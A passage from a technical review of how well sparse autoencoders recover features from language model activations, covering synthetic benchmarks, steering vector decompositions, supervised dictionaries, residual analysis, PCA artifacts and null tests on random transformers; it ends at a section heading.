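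| SAE type | Explained variance, designers' runs | MCC, designers' runs | Explained variance, independent runs | MMCS, independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | not tested | not tested | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.791 | 0.743 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.789 | 0.753 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.770 | 0.746 | 0.773 | 0.309 |

For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the explained variance is almost the same in both sets of runs, but the match score is more than twice as high in the designers' runs. MCC and MMCS are different measures, which could greatly affect this comparison. With 4,096 latents, a dictionary that perfectly recovered the most frequent features would have an MMCS of only about 0.35 over all 16,384 features, because most features would have no latent. A dictionary in which every latent mixed four features equally would score higher, at about 0.5.

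But the measure alone can't explain the gap. With 100 active latents, TopK reached an MMCS of 0.825, far more than any dictionary of 4,096 latents could average over all the features. The independent runs must have used wider dictionaries or averaged over latents instead of features. Wider dictionaries could explain part of the disagreement, but if the average was over latents, the likely cause is the training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned some of their settings for this kind of data, including JumpReLU's initial threshold and an extra loss term that revives inactive latents in Matryoshka SAEs.

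The failure of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in the independent runs is not inherent to either design. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK succeeds because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. On SynthSAEBench, however, the alternative solutions also reconstructed the activations less well. BatchTopK has a looser limit than TopK, so it should reconstruct about as well if given TopK's weights, but the trained BatchTopK SAE explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.90 for TopK. Training had apparently settled on a solution that scored poorly on the training objective.

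Other results point to training too. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* describes 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data with nested features. All reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary. A feature's best match typically scored 0.5–0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. The Conjecture team saw a similar combination when the L1 penalty was too low. The study covered only 10 of 165 planned combinations of settings, so better ones may exist.

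According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens performs much like one trained on 500 million on reconstruction and several other tests, but features that reappear across training runs become more common only with more data. A researcher who stops training when explained variance levels off may therefore stop before the feature directions have settled.

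### Whether the results carry over to language models

The conference version of *SynthSAEBench* calls the benchmark a lower-bound test. Every feature in it fits the linear representation hypothesis, while features in real networks may not, so an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that the main obstacle must be the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis. They don't claim that success on synthetic data implies success on a language model.

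The argument works only if the synthetic data are at least as easy as real activations in every relevant way. Some comparisons support this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the largest overlaps in their data are about as large as those between a billion random directions in 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of Gemma-2-2B. Interference also depends on the ratio of active features to dimensions. The benchmark has 34 active features in 768 dimensions, or 4%. The ratio for a layer of Gemma-2-2B is about 10% if the earlier estimate of 200–250 active features is right, so detection should be harder there.

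Real activations may be easier to decompose in another respect. The benchmark's directions are random, so features that often occur together overlap as much as any others. Training can arrange a network's features to limit interference, and Shi and colleagues note that the feature distribution and the training loss affect which features end up in superposition. If features that often occur together were nearly orthogonal, an SAE would have an easier task than it does with random directions.

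The experiment of Korznikov and colleagues is a weaker lower bound because its 100 dimensions are unrealistic and make the task harder. They argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, because their features are independent and real ones are not. BatchTopK recovered almost nothing in their experiment, but it had an MCC of about 0.75 in the SynthSAEBench designers' runs, despite the added correlation and hierarchy. The two scores measure different things, but the contrast suggests that crowding features into few dimensions can matter more than correlation between them.

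A single failed run is therefore weak evidence about a design. The gap between SAEs and probes on SynthSAEBench is stronger evidence, because it persisted across five SAE types, a range of sparsity levels and repeated training runs. The probes also show that the task was possible. This evidence applies to SAEs with far fewer latents than features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the realistic case.

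They also compared their results with earlier findings on language models. In both the synthetic data and language models, Matryoshka SAEs score well on latent quality despite weaker reconstruction, matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score worse on latent quality, and supervised probes beat SAEs. This agreement makes the benchmark more credible, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because they already knew these patterns when they designed the benchmark and had no independent way to set the number of features or the strength of the correlations.

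TopK's advantage over other SAE types on synthetic activations may not carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and found that versions with partly random weights scored nearly as well on standard benchmarks. They conclude that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simple synthetic data. But their main argument is that these benchmarks can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, so the comparison doesn't establish whether TopK recovers more features from a real model than the other types do.

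If two SAE designs differ slightly on synthetic data, most current benchmarks can't show whether they also differ on a language model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and tested whether standard benchmark scores rose with true recovery. When the test for spurious correlation removal removed many latents, its score tended to fall as recovery improved. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each on Gemma-2-2B, and on several measures a different variant scored best each time.

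Peng and colleagues tested on real models whether features from a small SAE reappear in every larger one, as they should if larger dictionaries keep the frequent features and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while PCA components mostly shared none and never more than 15%. These results suggest that recovery in order of frequency is not limited to synthetic data. However, the matches are between SAEs, so they would also include any error that all the SAEs make.

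## Known signals sent through the dictionaries of real language models

A known signal is a firmer test of an SAE than agreement with other SAEs, because the experimenter can compare the SAE's output with something fixed in advance. In real models, researchers have used steering vectors, concepts they can label from the text, and traces left by fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of documents) as known signals. These experiments don't compute gain and leakage as defined earlier, but several measure something close.

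### Anger and weddings

A steering vector is usually a difference between activations. To make GPT-2 XL write angrily, researchers subtracted its activations on "Calm" from those on "Anger", then added a multiple of the result to its activations while it continued a sentence beginning "I think you're". *Activation Steering with SAEs* (Conmy and Nanda, 2024) later tested whether an SAE could show what such vectors consist of.

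Their SAE had 131,072 latents, most of which never fired, and about 60 were active at a time. Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction error from 2.88 to 3.06, while replacing them with zeros raised it to more than 10. They judged a steering vector by the share of continuations that contained words from a target list and by how much the vector raised the model's error on ordinary text, so a better vector had a higher share for the same increase in error.

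The latent that fired most strongly on "Anger" was an anger latent, with 16% of the total score. Adding only that latent's direction steered better than adding the whole original vector. This result is good evidence that the direction matters to the model, but it doesn't measure recovery. The original vector contains everything that distinguishes the two prompts, including differences unrelated to anger. A decomposition with a gain of 1 would have kept those differences, but dropping them can improve steering.

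The wedding vector was the difference between activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Conmy and Nanda passed both sets of activations through the SAE and subtracted one reconstruction from the other. The reconstructed vector steered notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at large and small ones. At medium strengths, the residuals that the SAE left out therefore contributed to the steering.

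When the researchers kept only a few latents they could interpret, such as two for weddings, the vector became much worse, partly because they had ignored the second prompt. Subtracting three to five latents active only on the second prompt drastically improved a vector built from the strongest latents on the first. The researchers were not sure why these latents mattered so much.

Conmy and Nanda also found a use for SAEs that doesn't depend on good reconstruction. They had padded one prompt with spaces to match the length of the other, which added two latents for spaces to the wedding vector. Removing those two latents' directions from the original vector improved it.

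### A steering vector that decomposes like a zero vector

Conmy and Nanda decomposed each prompt's activations separately. Giving the steering vector itself to an SAE works much worse. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, traced the failure to two causes.

They built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. It was the average difference in layer-14 activations over 340 pairs of prompts:

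v = mean over pairs of (x₊ − x₋)

Here x₊ is the activation when the prompt ends with the corrigible answer, and x₋ is the activation when it ends with the other answer. They gave v to a Gemma Scope SAE, then gave the same SAE a vector of zeros. Four of the five highest-scoring latents were the same:

| Latent | Score on the corrigibility vector | Score on the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
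| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

A zero vector contains no features, so its scores come entirely from the SAE's offsets. The difference between the columns is the steering vector's contribution, which is about 6 out of 95 for latent 4888.

The offsets are large because ordinary activations contain a component that hardly depends on the text. Along latent 4888's direction, this component is strongly negative, and the encoder adds an offset of 86.20 to bring the usual reading to about zero. Subtracting x₋ from x₊ removes this component, so nothing cancels the offset. The steering vector is also much shorter than an ordinary activation, but scaling it up doesn't help because it can't restore the component that the subtraction removed.

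The frozen injection test avoids this error, because it adds v to a real activation, which still has its constant component.

### Negative components

The other cause is that a difference between activations has negative parts, which an SAE with non-negative scores can't represent. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the non-corrigible prompts. A share near half is unsurprising, since swapping the two sets of prompts would only reverse v. These latents should have negative scores in a decomposition of v, but an SAE that decomposes v directly can't assign them.

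The SAE may also give a positive score to a latent unrelated to the signal. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the non-corrigible prompts and not on the corrigible ones, so the vector v has a strong negative component along its direction. The SAE scored this latent at 0. Latent 3517 rarely fired on either kind of prompt, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of latent 14004. As a result, v has a positive component along latent 3517's direction, and the SAE gave that latent a positive score.

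Suppose an injection test uses a signal equal to −1 times the direction of latent 14004, latent 3517 reads along its own direction, and offsets have no effect. Latent 3517 then scores 0.82, which gives a gain of 0.82² = 0.67 and a leakage of 0.47. The reconstruction recovers two thirds of the signal but attributes it to latent 3517 instead of a decrease in latent 14004. As with Bal's pair of opposite features, the gain can be 1 if latent 14004 is already on strongly enough and latent 3517 stays off. An experimenter who injects a steering vector should therefore use activations from texts where the features the vector suppresses are present.

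Mayne and colleagues propose decomposing x₊ and x₋ separately and subtracting the scores. This allows negative values but also combines the errors of two reconstructions. Conmy and Nanda did something close to this for weddings, although they had one pair of prompts and an SAE they did not consider particularly good.

Another option is to keep the SAE's directions and compute new scores. Kharlapenko and colleagues, whose work Mayne and colleagues review, studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish. The SAE's reconstructions of these vectors performed much worse than the originals, so the researchers took initial scores from the encoder and then optimised them. This removes the problem with offsets, but when two latents point in nearly opposite directions, more than one set of scores can still fit.

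*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a separate BatchTopK SAE with very few latents, trained on steering vectors instead of activations. Its decoder has no offset, so every reconstruction is a non-negative sum of learned directions. Steering vectors are within this SAE's training distribution, and it can learn two opposite directions as separate latents. But its latents describe the steering vectors chosen for training, so they can't show whether an SAE trained on activations has the right features.

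### Labelled names in one sentence pattern

An experimenter who uses a steering vector knows its direction exactly but not everything it contains, while one who uses labelled text knows what is present but has to estimate the direction. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) estimated directions from labelled text, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary".

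Each sentence has three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John, who appears twice), and which of the two names comes first. Earlier work had identified 26 attention heads, components that move information between token positions, that together solve the task. For each value of each attribute, Makelov and colleagues averaged a head's activations over the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. For example,

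u_Mary = E[x | the indirect object is Mary] − E[x]

An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three of these vectors, one per attribute. These vectors form a supervised feature dictionary, which serves as the standard for judging SAEs.

The supervised dictionary is an estimate, so it needs a test too. To change Mary to Anna, the experimenter subtracts u_Mary from the activation and adds u_Anna. The edit succeeds if GPT-2 then predicts the same word as when it receives the activation from a sentence that contains Anna. In an earlier version of the study, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found over 80% agreement for nearly all the edits. Some subject edits were hard to judge because the prediction often matched even without the edit.

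Makelov and colleagues then looked at what an SAE's reconstruction and residual each contribute. They replaced the activations with their reconstructions and checked whether GPT-2 could still do the task. They also replaced them with the overall average plus the residual:

E[x] + (x − x̂)

If GPT-2 can still do the task with this input, the SAE has left task information in the residual. L1 SAEs trained only on sentences of this pattern did well on both tests, but those trained on general web text did not, so their residuals contained some of the information GPT-2 needed.

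To test whether the SAE separates the attributes, which a good reconstruction doesn't show, Makelov and colleagues also edited activations by removing latents active in the original sentence and adding latents active in the target sentence. They measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because replacing all of it would succeed trivially. With two changes per edit, L1 SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but Gated and TopK SAEs were competitive with it. The earlier version tested only L1 SAEs and concluded that SAEs fell short of supervised features.

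The Gated and TopK SAEs had an advantage because Makelov and colleagues trained them only on this sentence pattern and set the TopK SAEs to three active latents, the number of attributes. In the earlier version, which used L1 SAEs trained on web text, it often took changes to 32 or more latents to produce a noticeable effect. These SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on the task with decoder directions frozen at random values.

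A TopK SAE trained on a model's general training text also fell short in a smaller experiment. A four-layer model trained on children's stories read a passage about a child who loved a kind of animal and a sport, ending "really loved both". Supervised features could switch the animal or the sport. Changing two to eight latents of a TopK SAE trained on the same stories did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised features. TopK's good result on the name sentences therefore probably depended on its narrow training data as well as its design.

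### A stronger feature that hides a weaker one

One attention head in layer 10 uses both names. Removing either name changes GPT-2's preference for the correct name by about 0.5. This preference, the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, is normally about 3.3. The supervised vectors for indirect objects at this head are slightly longer than those for subjects.

Makelov and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on this head with four dictionary sizes and four penalties, and counted the names for which some latent had an F1 score of at least 0.5. In the best case, 85% of the names had such a latent when they were the indirect object, but only 10% did when they were the subject. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. An analyst who relied on these latents would conclude that the head makes little use of the subject, although removing either name has about the same effect.

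To test whether strength was the cause, they subtracted part of the indirect-object vectors from the activations and looked for subject latents again. The more they subtracted, the more subject names had a latent. This resembles a refitted injection test in reverse, since it weakens one known signal and measures how well the method recovers another. They saw a similar effect in artificial data with random directions of the same lengths, so the effect isn't specific to names.

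The L1 penalty may exaggerate small differences in strength. Without a latent, an isolated feature of strength a adds a² to the loss. With a latent at its best score, a − λ/2, the squared residual and the penalty add up to λa − λ²/4. The latent therefore lowers the loss by

a² − (λa − λ²/4) = (a − λ/2)²

With λ = 0.4, a latent lowers the loss by 0.01 for a feature of strength 0.30 and by 0.0025 for one of strength 0.25. The first feature is only 20% stronger, but learning it lowers the loss four times as much.

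### Published SAEs on two tasks

The method of Makelov and colleagues requires a task whose relevant attention heads are already known, and a separate SAE for each location in those heads. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) removes both requirements. It finds the relevant heads automatically, by estimating how much the model's answer depends on each connection when one attribute changes, then decomposes the heads' outputs with published residual-stream SAEs.

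A residual-stream SAE is not trained on the output h of a single head, so its encoder can't decompose h directly. Venhoff and colleagues take the latents that are active in the residual stream and keep those whose directions align with h at least as well as the average active latent. They then fit new scores by least squares:

z = (FᵀF)⁻¹ Fᵀh

The columns of F are the directions they kept.

On the name sentences, edits using supervised features changed GPT-2 Small's prediction correctly in over 90% of cases. Two published SAEs mostly failed to do this, and even 16 changes to their latents had little effect when the edit targeted the subject or the order of the names.

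The second task tested whether a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Edits using supervised features succeeded over 80% of the time in each of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. In the group of Gemma connections where edits most clearly changed the prediction, Gemma Scope SAEs succeeded in 40–50% of cases with 16 changes, compared with 0% without any. The size of the dictionary mattered most when few changes were allowed. With two changes, an SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded in 25% of cases, and one with about 16,000 succeeded in roughly 5%.

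Some of the shortfall may come from the procedure rather than the dictionaries. The rule for keeping latents could exclude a useful one, and least squares can produce negative scores, which the encoder never does. But the result agrees with that of Makelov and colleagues, whose general-purpose SAEs also did badly. Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, so avoiding the L1 penalty did not eliminate the shortfall.

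### Words and their grammatical roles

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, August 2026) shows how far reconstruction and feature quality can differ in recent models. The study used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. Each labelled concept pairs a word with a role, such as "actor" as subject, which gives 77 concepts for subjects, 77 for objects and 5 for verbs, or 159 in total.

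The experiment compared TopK SAEs, one trained on each of three language models and three embedding models, with supervised SAEs, whose objective has an extra term that ties latents to the labelled concepts. Feature quality is the probability that a concept's latent scores higher on a sentence with the concept than on one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Explained variance, TopK | Feature quality, TopK | Explained variance, supervised | Feature quality, supervised |
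|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.980 | 72.5% | 0.968 | 99.99% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.989 | 92.6% | 0.987 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.979 | 80.8% | 0.965 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971 | 94.1% | 0.998 | 99.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.984 | 94.0% | 0.989 | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990 | 97.9% | 0.991 | 99.5% |

In all three embedding models (the first three rows), the TopK SAE explained more variance than the supervised one but had worse features. For ModernBERT, choosing an SAE by explained variance would mean choosing the one with far worse features. Zhang and McCoy expected lower quality from TopK because its training doesn't specify what the features should be. The supervised SAEs show that a much better dictionary was available for several of these models.

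The quality scores are also more lenient than they look. A given occupation is the subject of about 1 in 77 sentences, so sentences without it are 76 times as common. At a quality of 94%, a typical sentence with the concept scores below 6% of the sentences without it, which puts four or five false matches above it for every sentence that has the concept.

Quality also barely penalises mixing. A latent that fires equally on "actor" as subject and "actor" as object would have a precision of only about 50% for "actor" as subject, but its quality would still be above 99%, because only about 1 in 77 of the sentences with a different subject has an actor as object.

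Zhang and McCoy propose that these models build each pair by combining a vector for the word with a vector for the role. To test this, they fitted a model of that combination to the activations and inverted it to construct an SAE with one latent per pair, without training the SAE. The constructed SAEs had a feature quality of 94.9% or higher and explained 92–99% of the variance. If the proposal is right, "actor" as subject and "actor" as object share a word vector, which a list of 159 separate latents doesn't show.

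### Traces of training documents

Fine-tuning can add a signal to a model's activations without anyone choosing its direction. The experimenter still knows which documents carry the signal, because the model was fine-tuned on them. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) investigates whether SAEs preserve this signal.

The study splits each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the residual, then trains a separate detector on each to tell whether a document was part of the fine-tuning data. In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detection was weaker from the reconstruction than from the full activation, and detectors recovered much of the lost signal from the residual. The residual gave better detection than the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and SAE across six architecture families.

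A detector might succeed for uninteresting reasons, such as differences in length or vocabulary between the training documents and the others, or longer residuals in one group. Checks on vector length, document length and word counts did not explain the pattern. A test with shuffled labels, which checks whether the detector finds differences between arbitrary groups, did not explain it either.

A signal can be easier to detect in the residual even when most of it is in the reconstruction, because ordinary text may vary much less in the residual. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 along some direction, and ordinary text varies along it with a standard deviation of 2. If the reconstruction keeps 0.9 of the signal and nearly all the ordinary variation, the signal there is about 0.45 standard deviations. If the residual holds the other 0.1 but has a standard deviation of only 0.05, the signal there is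 2 standard deviations.

Where the signal ends up also depends on what the SAE was trained on. An SAE trained before fine-tuning could not have learned directions that fine-tuning creates, so it would leave them in the residual even if it represented the original model perfectly. The cause matters less for privacy, because removing latents to hide what a model was trained on may leave the evidence in the residual either way.

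### What the residual contains

SAE residuals are partly predictable, so they are not just random noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from each activation to its residual, and the map predicted about half of the residual. A linear prediction of the residual's squared length accounted for over 90% of the variation in that length. Larger SAEs also mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones.

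Several distortions would make a residual linearly predictable. If an SAE returned every feature at 80% of its strength, the residual would be 0.2 times the activation (ignoring offsets), which a linear map could predict perfectly. If an SAE had no latent for some feature, that feature would remain in the residual, and a linear map could predict it as long as other features did not interfere much. False firings are harder to predict linearly because they depend on whether a reading crosses a threshold. Predictability alone therefore can't show whether a residual contains weakened features or missing ones.

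The half of the error that the map can't predict also harms the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to its size. According to a summary on the research site of IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, the study tested two ways to reduce this half. Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a solver that searches for better scores for each activation, reduced it very slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more. The encoder's limits therefore explain only a small part of this error, at least with the dictionaries tested.

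Gradient pursuit can still improve the overall reconstruction. In the same series of notes as Conmy and Nanda, Lewis Smith applied it to the dictionaries of L1 SAEs for a one-layer model. At the same number of active latents, gradient pursuit's reconstructions preserved the model's predictions significantly better than the encoder's. Some of this gain probably came from undoing shrinkage. The best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99, even when gradient pursuit was limited to far fewer latents. This fits the evidence from synthetic data that training with too few active latents damages the dictionary's directions.

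### How much the residual matters to the model

A small reconstruction error can still change a model's predictions a lot if it lies in directions that the model is sensitive to. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) found that SAE errors in GPT-2 Small changed the model's predictions two to four and a half times as much as random errors of the same length.

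Real activations vary mostly along a small share of the available directions, and a model may hardly respond to changes in the others. Random directions are therefore a weak comparison for the errors of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared SAE errors with random changes that better resemble natural variation, and the errors no longer had an unusually large effect. They still affected predictions about as much as a natural change of the same size, so they are not harmless noise.

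Training SAEs on text from the domain of interest can make the residual smaller. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text explained up to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones and left a smaller linearly predictable error. This agrees with the result from the name sentences, where SAEs trained on the task kept information that general SAEs lost. However, the resulting dictionary covers only one domain.

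### Probes on activations, latents and reconstructions

Another way to test what an SAE loses is to train classifiers on its input and on its output, using the same labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on raw activations across more than a hundred datasets. The comparison included difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels, where a good set of features ought to help. Probes on latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement.

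This result alone doesn't show that the SAEs lost information. A probe on a few latents might do worse because the SAE splits the concept among many latents, and a larger probe could use them all. A probe on the full reconstruction avoids this problem because the reconstruction has the same form as the original activation.

Smith and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used such probes to detect harmful requests in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Probes on raw activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from training. Probes on reconstructions did significantly worse on those new prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Probes on small sets of latents also generalised worse. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

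Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that such comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. A probe needs labels for a concept somebody has already thought of, but an SAE can suggest new concepts. Researchers can then label examples and test the suggestion separately, so mixed or weakened latents do less harm. Missing features are still a problem for discovery. In the layer-10 head, most subject names had no good latent, so an analyst studying only the latents would have had little reason to look for those names.

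## Components that appear without a matching feature

Injection tests cannot show that a component is spurious, so researchers also need null tests. In a null test, they remove the structure of interest and run the same method with the same settings. If the method still returns the same components, those components are not evidence that the structure exists in the real data. For example, ICA finds spikes in pure noise.

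### Waves that PCA creates

PCA tends to return wave-shaped components when the data change smoothly over time or space, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn (2023) showed this for the kinds of signals neuroscientists often record. Dyer and Kording call such results hallucinations in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023).

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple case. Every neuron in a group responds with the same bell-shaped pulse z(t), and neuron i responds with strength a_i. One component describes this perfectly. But if researchers record the neurons in separate sessions, the pulse arrives slightly earlier or later each time, by τ_i:

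a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

PCA now returns another component, the slope z′(t), which goes up and then down like one cycle of a wave. If the pulse is Gaussian and the shifts are typically 0.3 times its standard deviation, this component's variance is about 4.5% of the pulse's. An analyst could easily mistake it for a separate signal.

Mistakes of this kind can last for decades. Geneticists used PCA to map human genetic variation across continents and read the gradients and waves on the maps as traces of ancient migrations. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) found that these patterns resemble waves that PCA produces for mathematical reasons.

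### Why a random walk looks like a curve

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a path with no structure at all. In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, each random step is nearly at right angles to all the others, so the walk has no preferred direction. Its score on component k nevertheless follows a cosine over time, and that component has a fixed share of the variance:

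score at step t ∝ cos(πkt/n)

share of variance = 6/(π²k²)

Here n is the number of steps. The cosines arise because positions close together in time share most of their steps. The scores over time are eigenvectors of the matrix of inner products between positions, and a matrix has the same eigenvectors as its inverse. For a random walk, apart from the two ends, the inverse turns any sequence y_t into 2y_t − y_{t−1} − y_{t+1}. Applied to a cosine, this gives

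2cos(ωt) − cos(ω(t−1)) − cos(ω(t+1)) = 2(1 − cos ω) cos(ωt)

The result is the same cosine times a constant, so cosines are the eigenvectors. For slow waves the constant is close to ω², so the variance is proportional to 1/ω². Since ω = πk/n, the variance is also proportional to 1/k².

The first two components therefore hold about 76% of the variance, and the first 12 hold 95%. The path enters a new dimension at every step, but an analyst might conclude from these percentages that it is nearly two-dimensional. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1.

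Other researchers had studied training with the same kind of plot, applying PCA to a network's parameters as they changed. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did this for ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. The curves strongly resembled those of a random walk, so one can learn little about training from their shape. But the first component held more variance than it would in a random walk, which is evidence that the parameters drifted in a consistent direction.

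These are parameters, not activations, but a similar effect could produce the circle of weekdays. Suppose each day has its own direction, with a cosine of 0.1 between neighbouring days and 0 between all others. PCA's top two components then place the days on a circle in the right order and capture 39% of the variance. Without the slight similarity between neighbours, any two perpendicular directions in the space the days span would capture 33%, so the choice of top two components would be arbitrary. A circle in a PCA plot may therefore show nothing more than a slight similarity between neighbouring days. The evidence that some models calculate with the circle does not depend on the plot.

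### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

For SAEs, an obvious null is a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
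|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Random, in the same way |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Trained |
| Control | Trained | New random noise at every occurrence of a token |

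Llama 3.1 70B scored each latent by describing it from examples, then judging from the description which marked tokens really activated it. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed close to chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on reconstruction measures. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits an earlier result of Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its interpretability scores.

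The latents of the random models are not necessarily spurious. A random transformer still gives each token a consistent vector, which the residual stream carries through the layers, so a latent that fires on one particular word matches something real in the activations. Only the control removes this consistency, which explains why its scores collapsed. Randomising the weights tests whether a high score requires learned computation, and the larger models can mostly reach high scores without it.

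Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how a latent's activity was distributed over tokens, which they measured with entropy. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that fires on a single token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise, so even in later layers their latents fired on only one or a few tokens. Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is, because the control, whose latents mean nothing, had high entropy throughout.

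Labels for less superficial properties may better distinguish trained models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are already sparse in the text. Unlike rare words, chess concepts such as knight forks need not be sparse in the input.

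### Three baselines with frozen parts

A null test can also leave the network alone and disable part of the decomposition. Korznikov and colleagues did this on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
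- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random, and training can turn each one only as long as its cosine with its starting direction is at least 0.8.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that the encoder reads are random and never change, but the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They reported that the baselines scored about as well as full training on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 compared with 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 compared with 0.72). The interpretability score measures how accurately GPT-4o-mini predicts, from a description of a latent, whether a text activates it, so guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing transfers latent scores from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". This edit should change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French.

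No baseline achieved all three results. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
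| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder did best on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder did best on editing. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so it was not purely random. When they drew the directions uniformly, explained variance fell to 0.430.

Across all layers and SAE types, full training was significantly better than the baselines in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that no gap exists.

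The editing scores outside layer 12 are not very informative. The score averages how often the target changes and how often everything else stays the same, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On layer 19, the fully trained SAEs scored 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for full training. The baselines match the fully trained SAEs in these cases mainly because none of the SAEs could edit the model well.

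The interpretability result also needs care, because interpretability and probing depend on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and two of the three baselines leave the encoder free to learn. The soft-frozen decoder scored about as well as full training, but when the encoder's directions were random, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

### How much a cosine limit of 0.8 allows

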